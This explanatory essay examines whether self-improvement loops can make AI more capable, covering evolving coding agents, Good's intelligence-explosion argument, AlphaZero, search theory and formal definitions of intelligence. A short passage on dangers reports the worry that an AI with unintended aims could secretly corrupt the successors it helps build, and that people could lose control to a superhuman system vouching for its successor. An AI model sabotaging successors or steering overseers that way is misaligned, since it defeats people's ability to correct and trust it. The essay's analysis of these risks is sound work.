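# Can self-improvement loops make AI more capable? Definitions of intelligence, tests and forecasts

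## Self-improvement loops and the terms used about them

A self-improvement loop is a cycle in which a system changes itself or its successor, a test or a person scores the change, and the good changes are kept. AI systems could do some of the research that produces better AI systems, which could then do that research better still. AI companies have started to work this way, using each generation of models to help build the next. People disagree about whether such loops can make AI much more capable, and how fast, including the experts at the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

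Most of these systems run on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to improve the network's performance on a huge body of data. The computation used for this is called training compute. After training, the weights usually stay fixed ("frozen"), and every later use of the model takes inference compute, which grows with the number of copies running and how long each one works on a problem. Companies also use a lot of compute on experiments that test ideas before the expensive training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts this experimental compute separately, because a shortage of it could hold research back no matter how good the AI researchers became.

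A model by itself produces only text. To act as an agent, it needs a harness, the code, tools and prompts that let it run commands, edit files, look at the results and try again. Rewriting a harness is much cheaper than training a new model, so most published self-improvement experiments on a modest budget change the harness rather than the model's weights. They usually measure progress on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, for example, an agent gets a software repository and a description of a problem, and tests then check whether its edits fixed the problem.

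### The parts of a loop

Every loop of this kind needs something that proposes changes, a target and an evaluator. The target is what the loop's scores are meant to measure, and the evaluator is the test, program or person that scores each change against the target. The loop also needs resources, mostly computation and time, and a way to keep what worked so that each round doesn't start from scratch.

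Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, compress this into one line:

$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k; \Phi_k)$$

Here $X_k$ is the thing the loop modifies at version $k$, $\Phi_k$ is the feedback, and $I_k$ is the "improver", the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. $X$ can be a single answer, a model's weights, a harness or a set of practice tasks. $X$ can also be the improver itself, in which case $I_{k+1}$ differs from $I_k$. Much of the confusion about self-improving AI comes from seeing $X$ get better and assuming that the improver $I$ got better too.

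A self-improvement loop can extend beyond a single program. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research and development system, including the processes that generate, evaluate, train and deploy successor models. People, AI agents, automated tests and data centres can together form a loop even if no program rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces this point back to the earliest version of the idea. Throughout the literature, the "self" in "self-improvement" is used in this loose sense.

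A much smaller loop is easier to follow through one full round. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own harness. The name refers to an older theoretical design, the Gödel machine, which would accept only those changes to itself that it could prove beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so the Darwin version tests its changes instead. The starting agent was a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The target was the agent's score on SWE-bench. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a later study of the run's released logs, fills in some of the detail. A round goes like this:

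1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance is proportional to $\sigma(10(s-0.5))/(1+c)$, where $s$ is its score, $c$ is the number of children it already has, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With no children on either side, an agent scoring 50% is about ten times as likely to be picked as one scoring 20%. Having one child halves an agent's chance.
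2. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of one of the parent's attempts at a task, including the results of tests the parent never saw. It then writes a proposal for an improvement, under instructions not to tailor it to that one task.
3. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming job and carries it out on its own harness code. The result is a child agent.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it does well enough it moves on to 60, and the strongest agents go on to 200.
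5. Any child that still runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0%. Its ancestors had replaced an editing tool that could only show or overwrite whole files with one that could show selected lines and replace a single string. They had also added a routine that made several attempts at a task and had another model choose among them. The new harness also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the starting harness scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. The weights, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed throughout.

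### Five claims that sound alike

"The AI improved itself" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

In the weakest sense of self-improvement, a system retries an answer. In a method called Self-Refine, one model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it. Revising may make the answer better or worse, and nothing carries over to the next task. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which models that corrected themselves without outside evidence ended up with worse answers than they started with.

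A stronger claim is that the system keeps an improvement, meaning that a change to its weights or harness helps it do better on later tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly did this. Its improved editing tool remained in the next round and still worked when the researchers swapped in a different model.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a system that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself, since modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. It seems plausible for the step of editing the code, but less so for the step of deciding what to change, because their setup used o1 for that step and o1 stayed the same throughout. The distinction is even clearer in AIDE², where an outer agent rewrites an inner research agent. The inner agent got better over successive rewrites, but the outer agent did not change during the main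 run. To test whether a system has become better at improving, and not only better at its task, researchers have to give the old and new improvers the same starting point and the same budget, and see which gets further.

Even if the new system does get further, it doesn't follow that progress sustains its own acceleration. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. AI progress could also speed up for years simply because companies keep buying more chips and hiring more people. Self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define the term, means that AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding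 up without any growth in such outside inputs. A steepening curve therefore can't show whether acceleration is self-sustaining unless someone has accounted for those inputs.

The most extreme claim is that progress reaches a mathematical singularity, where capability becomes infinite by a fixed date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. A model that predicts a singularity may describe part of the path well and then stop applying before that date. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite at a fixed date, so even proof of self-sustaining acceleration would not prove that a singularity will occur.

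"Intelligence explosion" can refer to either of the last two. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities going to infinity in finite time. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, uses it for years of progress happening in months or less. The second kind would be an enormous event but doesn't require anything to become infinite, so rejecting the first kind as absurd gives no reason to reject the second.

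### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

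This is mostly a matter of definition up to "could design even better machines". One small gap is that the machine is compared with any one person, while thousands of people work on frontier AI today. That gap looks easy to close, because software can run in many copies.

Good asserts the remaining steps with the word "unquestionably" and doesn't argue for them. As Ord notes, Good leaves it implicit that the process repeats, with the first machine designing a second, the second a third, and so on. Repetition wouldn't guarantee an explosion either. Suppose each machine designs a better successor, but the improvement halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every machine would be better than its maker, but the total gain would never reach 22%. Nothing Good says before "unquestionably" rules this out.

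The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the missing premise with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. With that premise, as Yampolskiy recounts, the argument works by induction, and a machine that can build a slightly better one leads after enough generations to superintelligence. But the thesis is an empirical claim and could be false. Cunningham and colleagues point to two ways an intelligence explosion could fail even if research were fully automated. Good ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or research may be limited by something that intelligence doesn't supply, such as data or chips for experiments.

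### What "recursive self-improvement" refers to

The phrase itself came after Good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised it in the 2000s and may have coined it. People have used it inconsistently since.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, defines recursive self-improvement in its *Technical primer* (November 2026) as the full automation of AI research and development, with no need for human intervention. Ord uses the term very broadly, including for cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. Cunningham and colleagues mostly set the term aside and ask about self-sustaining acceleration instead. People who build software agents apply the term to loops that rewrite prompts, tools or code around a model whose weights stay fixed, a usage that *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) both documents and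 adopts.

If AI agents write and run nearly all of a company's code and people choose the projects, this is already recursive self-improvement by Ord's definition but not by AISI's. Cunningham and colleagues would ask whether the company's progress would keep speeding up if its headcount and supply of chips were frozen, which can't be determined from how much of the code AI writes.

These differences cause trouble. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes an October 2026 meeting he attended, where a working group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The group soon realised that it had to clarify the term, including whether a process counted if humans were still needed for some steps. If so, recursive self-improvement seemed to be happening already. The meaning of a forecast also depends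 on how the forecaster uses the term. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't ignite an intelligence explosion. Ord uses the term broadly, so his forecast is compatible with AI doing a great deal of AI research.

From here on, "recursive self-improvement" means a self-improvement loop whose gains also make the system better at producing the next gains. This is close to Yampolskiy's formula, a system that "gets better at getting better", but it doesn't include the expectation that the gains keep growing. The definition doesn't specify how much of the work people do. It also doesn't specify whether the process speeds up or dies out, which is the separate question of self-sustaining acceleration.

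### Why fast self-improvement could be dangerous

The basic worry is that capabilities could improve faster than people can respond to them. AI that speeds up AI research would bring forward dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and AISI warns that this could outpace the work of measuring those abilities, assessing the risks and testing safeguards. Ord adds that bigger jumps between models would deny society the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems, and that a leading developer could pull so far ahead that the winner takes everything. Ord also raises a worry specific to loops, that one AI with unintended aims could deliberately corrupt every successor it helps to build. Squeezing a few years of progress into a few months might be enough to cause these problems, even without a singularity. Keeping people in charge of each step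 is the obvious protection, but the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, has warned that recursive self-improvement could remove humans from the loop (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Conitzer thinks people could lose control in practice even while formally keeping it. Judges deciding on bail already tend to defer to an opaque risk score, and it would be harder still to overrule a superhuman system arguing that its even more capable successor is safe.

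## The argument that a target, a loop and resources produce intelligence

Good's argument begins with a machine that is already cleverer than any person. A more basic argument tries to explain where such a machine could come from. It holds that nobody has to understand intelligence in order to build it, because a loop that keeps whatever scores better will get there, given a suitable target and enough computation. Written out, it goes like this:

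1. If a loop varies a system and keeps the variants that score better against a target, the score goes up.
2. More computation and time buy more rounds, so a loop with enough of both reaches a high score.
3. A system that scores highly on a rich enough set of targets is intelligent.
4. So a loop with a rich enough set of targets and enough resources produces intelligence.

People who expect an intelligence explosion then add Good's step, in which whatever comes out of the loop takes over running it.

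Each premise leaves something out. If the evaluator is accurate, keeping only the better variants stops the score from falling, but the score rises only if a better variant is within reach of the current system. If every round has some chance, however tiny, of producing the best possible system, the loop will eventually find it, but so would a program that wrote out every possible piece of software in order. The premise about resources is therefore of little use unless "enough" means an amount of computation that somebody could really have. Whether high scores amount to intelligence depends on how wide the set of targets is, since a loop could produce a system that excels at one target and is useless at everything else.

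### Two loops that worked

The usual evidence for the argument is that loops like this have already succeeded, once in nature and several times in board games.

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer. Organisms vary, some leave more descendants than others, and those descendants inherit the traits that helped. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) dates the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to about 5 million years ago. At 20 to 25 years a generation, that makes 200,000 to 250,000 generations, which isn't many for such a large difference in what the two species can do. But the process started with an ape's brain, which had taken more than three billion years to evolve, and selection acted on a whole population in each generation.

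Natural selection also had a very good evaluator, because the physical world determined without error whether an organism reproduced. Genes also turned out to be convenient to vary. Hall quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who found it hard to see how small genetic changes could produce so many interesting changes in an animal.

This proves that a blind loop can produce general intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about how often that happens or what resources it takes. The target was reproduction, and bacteria have been through vastly more rounds of selection than apes without evolving brains. Hall notes that Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, yet kept nearly the same technology for 100,000 years. There is also a selection effect, because only a species that the process had made intelligent could ask how likely that was.

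The evidence from board games is much better documented. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go by playing itself. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, a search program uses those outputs to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and it usually picks a stronger move than the network would alone. The program plays a whole game against itself this way, and the rules determine the winner. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the actual result, which makes the next search stronger.

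Starting from random moves, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games, and produced a program stronger than any earlier Go program.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

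AlphaZero's makers gave it no human games, but they did give it what the paper calls "perfect knowledge of the game rules". AlphaZero used the rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to tell when a game was over and to score the result. The loop therefore had a ready-made, exact simulator of the game and an evaluator that was never wrong. The makers also matched the network's design to the grid of the board, and they used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips just to generate the games.

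Self-play also ensures that a program always has an opponent of its own strength, so even small improvements change who wins. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, so the results don't show whether the beginner has become slightly better or worse.

### How the scoring determines the cost

Mathematicians have analysed a much simpler loop exactly, and their analysis shows how much depends on that kind of feedback. The target is a secret string of $n = 100$ bits. The loop starts with a random string. In each round it makes a copy, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/100, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original.

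Suppose first that the score is the number of correct bits. If $s$ bits are still wrong, the chance that a round fixes exactly one of them and touches nothing else is

$$s \cdot \frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1} \geq \frac{s}{en}$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. At the start about 50 bits are wrong and this chance is about 18%, so improvements come every few rounds. With one wrong bit left it is 0.37%, and the last correction takes about 270 rounds on average. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* uses this inequality to prove that the total grows no faster than $n \log n$, which is why *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) can treat the problem as an easy one. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, derived a far more precise formula. Its main terms are

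$$e\,n\ln n - 1.89\,n + \tfrac{1}{2}e\ln n$$

which comes to about 1,070 rounds for 100 bits.

Now suppose only the fully correct string scores and every other string gets zero. Because all the wrong strings score the same, the loop accepts every random change until it reaches the target. According to a result cited in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020), this takes about $1.58 \times 2^n$ rounds, or $2 \times 10^{30}$ for 100 bits. At a billion rounds a second, that is about 60 trillion years. Trying the strings in order would be roughly three times faster, because the loop keeps returning to strings it has already tried.

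A better loop wouldn't make this search feasible. *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis* (2018) gives formulas for a loop that flips each bit with probability $c/n$. When each correct bit adds to the score, the loop needs about $\frac{e^c}{c} n \ln n$ rounds, so raising the average from one flip per round to three makes it about two and a half times slower. When only the full string scores, the loop needs about $\frac{1}{1-e^{-c}}2^n$ rounds. The factor in front of $2^n$ is about 1.58 at $c=1$, and tuning can at most bring it down towards 1. No method can average much less than half of $2^{100}$ guesses, because a wrong guess rules out only one string and provides no information about the others.

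A target can even lead the loop away from the answer. Suppose the score rises with every *wrong* bit, except that the fully correct string scores highest. The loop then moves toward the string with every bit wrong. From there, it can reach the answer only by flipping all 100 bits in one round, which has a chance of 1 in $10^{200}$.

In one intermediate case, a bit counts only when all the bits before it are correct, and the loop needs about 8,600 rounds. A lot of real work is probably closer to this case, since an early mistake in a long proof or program can hide the value of everything after it.

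In all of these cases, the string is the same length and the loop makes changes in the same way. Only the scoring differs, and it determines whether the loop needs a thousand rounds or more than anyone could ever run. So the premise about resources needs the condition that the target rewards partial progress of a kind the loop's changes can make.

The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of scoring the candidates. On some problems, a method that moves towards higher scores beats one that moves towards lower scores, but it loses by the same total amount on the rest. A method's performance depends on how closely it fits the problems it is used on, which Wolpert describes with a probability distribution $P(f)$ over scoring functions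 $f$.

The theorems leave room for a loop to beat guessing on real problems. In nearly all possible scoring functions, a candidate's score has nothing to do with the scores of similar candidates, but real problems are rarely like that. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for a tie. If every function in a set is equally likely, all methods tie on average only when the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that if you shuffle which candidate gets which score in any function in the set, the result is always in the set too. Shuffling the scores in the easy bit-string problem almost always produces noise, so a set of problems where similar candidates get similar scores fails the condition. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem people care about in practice are unlikely to meet it.

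Wolpert also warns the other side that structure in real problems doesn't show that any particular method suits that structure. Choosing the method that did best on held-out tests isn't guaranteed to work without some assumption about future problems, and over all possible problems it does no better than choosing the worst. People are right not to choose the worst in practice, but that choice assumes that future problems will resemble the tests. A loop that picks its own improvements by test score depends on the same assumption.

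### Loops that produce little or no skill

One objection is that most of what people mean by intelligence doesn't come with a usable score. Unlike checkmate, "become a better mathematician" has no exact definition. A program can check a formal proof, but the check doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. If a target is too vague to distinguish a better system from a worse one, the loop has no basis for selection and does no better than the loop searching for a full string of 100 bits.

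The objection is correct for targets where nobody can recognise an improvement, but there are fewer of these than it implies. A loop needs a way to compare candidates, which doesn't require a definition of success. Natural selection produced intelligence without a definition of it, and people can often tell which of two explanations is better without being able to say why. A loop can also work with unreliable comparisons. If a judge picks the better of two candidates only 60% of the time, a majority of 101 judgements will be right about 98% of the time, provided the errors are independent.

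The judges' independence matters a lot because if they all tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, adding more judges won't help, and the loop will get better at producing confident answers. For many real targets, then, vagueness is less likely to stop a loop than to make it optimize for something slightly different from what its makers wanted.

Another objection is historical. Hall reports that AI researchers had come to call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", after fifty years of systems that learned for a while and then "ran out of steam". The best known were two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat: AM, which explored mathematical concepts, and Eurisko, which could also revise its own rules of thumb. Both looked impressive early on and then stalled.

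Hall blames the growth of the search space, since every new concept can be combined with all the others. With 10 operations, for example, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps, and with 20 there are 3.2 million. Each discovery therefore makes the next one harder to find, unless the new concepts also help to narrow the search.

Hall also gives the best reply, which is that evolution faced the same difficulty and, by this reasoning, should have stopped at single-celled life. Since it didn't, there must be some way to keep the search manageable as complexity grows. This is a fair inference, but it doesn't show what the method is.

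AlphaGo Zero arrived ten years later and is a clear counterexample to the stronger versions of the bootstrap objection. It taught itself from nothing and didn't stall until it was far beyond human level. Its successor, AlphaZero, also used its network to narrow the search, as Hall had asked. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and won by concentrating on the promising ones. Still, the rules of a board game never change, so the space that AlphaZero searched didn't grow as it learned. AM and Eurisko had the harder job of choosing which concepts to work with. Judging whether loops built from language models can avoid stalling requires newer experiments.

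### Skill without generality

AlphaZero is "general" in a limited sense. The same learning method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. DeepMind's researchers designed the general method, and each run of the loop produced a network specialized in one game.

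So success at a target doesn't establish the premise that connects skill to intelligence. Hall describes a more fundamental argument, that any learning system good enough to be useful will be too narrow to count as general. The argument is that any system that learns from limited evidence needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations over others before seeing the data. A stronger bias speeds up learning, but over a narrower range of problems.

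François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, went further in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He cited the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that general intelligence doesn't exist and that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. (He later proposed a definition of intelligence based on how efficiently a system learns.) Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute the same year.

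Yudkowsky replies that generality comes in degrees, and uses coin flips to show how. Imagine a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance. It's ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead looks at the flips so far. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for instance, the general rule puts the chance of heads at about two thirds. Within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well on the 73% coin as the specialised rule does, and it can adapt to a coin of any other bias. But it can't detect that a sequence alternates between heads and tails, which a person would spot quickly. Each more general rule handles a wider range of real-world patterns and does only slightly worse on pure noise.

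This answers the no-free-lunch version of the objection, since the theorems only rule out doing better than chance across *all* problems, including the vast majority that nobody will ever meet. But it doesn't show that a loop will turn narrow capability into broad capability. Humans can work on the Moon and octopuses can't, as Yudkowsky says, but natural selection did not favor our ancestors for their performance there. Nobody knows how varied the targets have to be before the easiest way to score well on them is to become broadly capable.

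Hall answers the argument from inductive bias by saying that a community can be more general than its members. Individual scientists get stuck on particular approaches, but these differ from one scientist to another, so science as a whole eventually tries one that fits. Hall reasons that if machines can match human scientists, a community of them can do the same. He concludes that learning without limit is possible and that science is an example. His evidence doesn't establish this, because science may have a limit that it hasn't reached yet. But his argument is a good reason to doubt that one learner's bias limits a loop made of many learners.

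### Intelligence without acceleration

Even a loop that produced broad intelligence might then improve only slowly. AlphaGo Zero had the kind of feedback that people expect to cause an intelligence explosion, because each better network improved the training of the next, but its progress still slowed down. Starting from random moves, it took less than 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, which had a rating of 3,739 on the Elo scale of playing strength. A larger version trained for 40 days and reached 5,185.

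Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives a reason to expect this more generally. He adapts a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence $I$ grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, divided by the system's resistance to improvement:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}$$

The numerator is effort, which comes partly from the system itself and partly from outside. If resistance is constant ($\alpha_r = 0$), intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance rises with intelligence, growth settles towards a steady rate, $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$, so there is no explosion.

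To judge which is more likely, Benthall looks at prediction, which almost any intelligent activity requires. An ideal predictor would use Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible a hypothesis was beforehand (its prior) with how well it explains the data. Benthall finds four ways to predict better:

- *Accuracy.* A system can follow the rule more exactly, but no more exactly than perfectly.
- *Speed.* It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
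- *Prior.* It could start with better assumptions, but has no intelligent way of choosing them without data.
- *Data.* It can learn from more or better data, which has no fixed limit but which it has to get from the world.

Benthall therefore thinks a system that only rewrites its own code will run out of improvements and will then need more hardware and data to keep improving. He admits that his argument isn't decisive.

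The main weakness is that a limit can be well beyond what systems can do today. Applying Bayes' rule exactly takes far too much computation for most real problems, so today's approximations may be much worse than the best the same chips could do. MIRI similarly replies that any learner needs some experience to master a new problem, but that this could take days rather than decades. AlphaGo Zero produced all of its own data, because a computer can determine the result of any Go game from the rules alone.

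Benthall's objection is strongest where no such simulator exists. Finding out whether a drug works, for example, requires some measurements that thinking can't replace. AI research falls between Go and medicine, since its experiments run on computers but can use a lot of expensive computation.

Chollet's 2017 essay argues from experience instead. The MIRI reply quotes him as saying that self-improving loops are already everywhere. Better manufacturing robots can make better robots, larger empires can conquer more territory, and richer investors can earn more. None has grown explosively, because another part of the system becomes a bottleneck or something counteracts the growth. Science is the closest comparison to self-improving AI, and Chollet says it advances at a steady, linear pace. His earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, argued that scientific progress was linear even though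 the number of scientists and engineers had been growing exponentially.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample is the world economy, which has grown exponentially even though it is also full of bottlenecks. This refutes the claim that such loops never achieve exponential growth, but it gives little support for an intelligence explosion, because an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. On science, he mostly concedes the point about recent history and blames bureaucracy, without offering much evidence.

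The meaning of "linear" is also unclear here, because Chollet's comparison of physics before and after 1950 has no unit. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a later paper against the singularity hypothesis cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains. But a gain that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead gives a player odds of about 3 to 1 and a 400-point lead about 10 to 1, so the odds of winning rise exponentially as the rating lead rises linearly.

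The claim of Chollet's that matters most for AI is that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had the same computers. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, limited by slow experiments, and that making only the computers a thousand times faster would speed it up by a factor of 5 at most. Every loop on Chollet's list, including science, has depended on people who think no faster than their grandparents did. If the speed of human thought held these loops back, rather than experiments, data or money, their history is a poor guide to a loop in which AI does the thinking. Otherwise, it's a good one.

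## Choosing a definition of intelligence

The argument about targets and loops includes the premise that a system is intelligent if it scores highly on a rich enough set of targets. This is true almost automatically under some definitions of intelligence and false under others. Psychologists and AI researchers have proposed dozens of definitions. Three that have formulas are enough to show where the definitions differ, because the same loop can make progress under one and none under another.

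Intelligence is hard to define partly because people describe it as the ability to acquire goals, which can mean several things. Suppose a woman plays an unfamiliar video game. If a friend tells her to reach the exit and she does, she has attained a goal that somebody else set. If nobody explains the game and she works out that she has to reach the exit, she has discovered the goal. If after an hour she can clear levels she couldn't at the start, she has gained a new ability.

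"Goal attainment" here means reaching a goal that someone has set, and "goal discovery" means working out what the goal is without instructions. A system can have either ability without the other. A chess program can win without having to discover that winning is the goal, and many people see the goal of a game at once but never get good at it. Choosing one's own goals is another ability, which none of the three definitions requires.

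### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boil many earlier definitions down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version places an agent in an environment, which could be a maze, a card game or a stock market. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent's intelligence is

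$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
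- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58.

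*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects this use of Occam's razor. One reason for doubt is that an environment with a short program may not be one that anybody cares about. If running a hospital takes 100 more bits to describe than a simple guessing game, success at it counts about $10^{30}$ times less than success at the game.

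A toy case shows how the weights work. Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents earn these rewards in them:

| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0156 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.0625 \times 0.2 + 0.0156 \times 0.1 \approx 0.239$, and agent B scores about 0.220. A counts as more intelligent because it does better in the simplest environment, which has the largest weight, even though B's average reward is twice as high.

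### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to fix a reference machine, which is roughly a choice of programming language. If the first environment takes 4 bits in another language and the second takes 2, A's total falls to 0.108 and B's rises to 0.277. The ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

The usual defence is that switching languages changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Such a constant is harmless in many uses of $K$, but here $K$ is in an exponent, so a difference of $c$ bits changes a weight by a factor of $2^c$. In the toy case, two bits were enough to change the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change, but they expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents, provided that both machines are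 simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a poor choice of reference machine, which sets the weights, can badly distort the scores. They start with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under a given set of weights because it always takes the action with the greatest expected reward under them. They then imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If the score is instead computed with weights that give this environment 99.9% of the total, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

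They also show that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, comes close to the top score under some choice of weights.

These weights are rigged, and Leike and Hutter say that the machines that produce them should count as unnatural. But nobody has found a principled test for whether a machine is natural. One proposal is to accept only machines with a short translation to some standard machine, but choosing the standard machine raises the same problem.

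Leike and Hutter prove that for any two agents that behave differently, each does better than the other in some computable environment. So however big the improvement, a new agent can't rank above the old one under every weighting of all computable environments. A loop can make progress that holds under every weighting only on a limited set of environments, and somebody has to choose that set.

The measure is also hard to apply in practice because no program can compute $K$ in general. Finding the shortest program that produces something requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", so any real test has to approximate it. Legg and Hutter suggest running an agent in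 a large sample of simulated environments and replacing $K$ with a quantity that also accounts for running time.

### What the universal measure counts

The definition is mainly about goal attainment, but it also involves some goal discovery, because the agent doesn't start out knowing what earns reward. Legg and Hutter borrowed the idea from animal experiments, where researchers use food as a reward because they can't explain the task to a rat. As they point out, this mixes up solving a task with learning what the task is. A low score could mean that the agent never understood the task, or that it understood but couldn't do it. To separate the two, an experimenter could explain the goal to one group of agents and not to another. Even then, an agent that gets a running score has an easier job than the woman with the video game, who may get no sign that she is on the right track.

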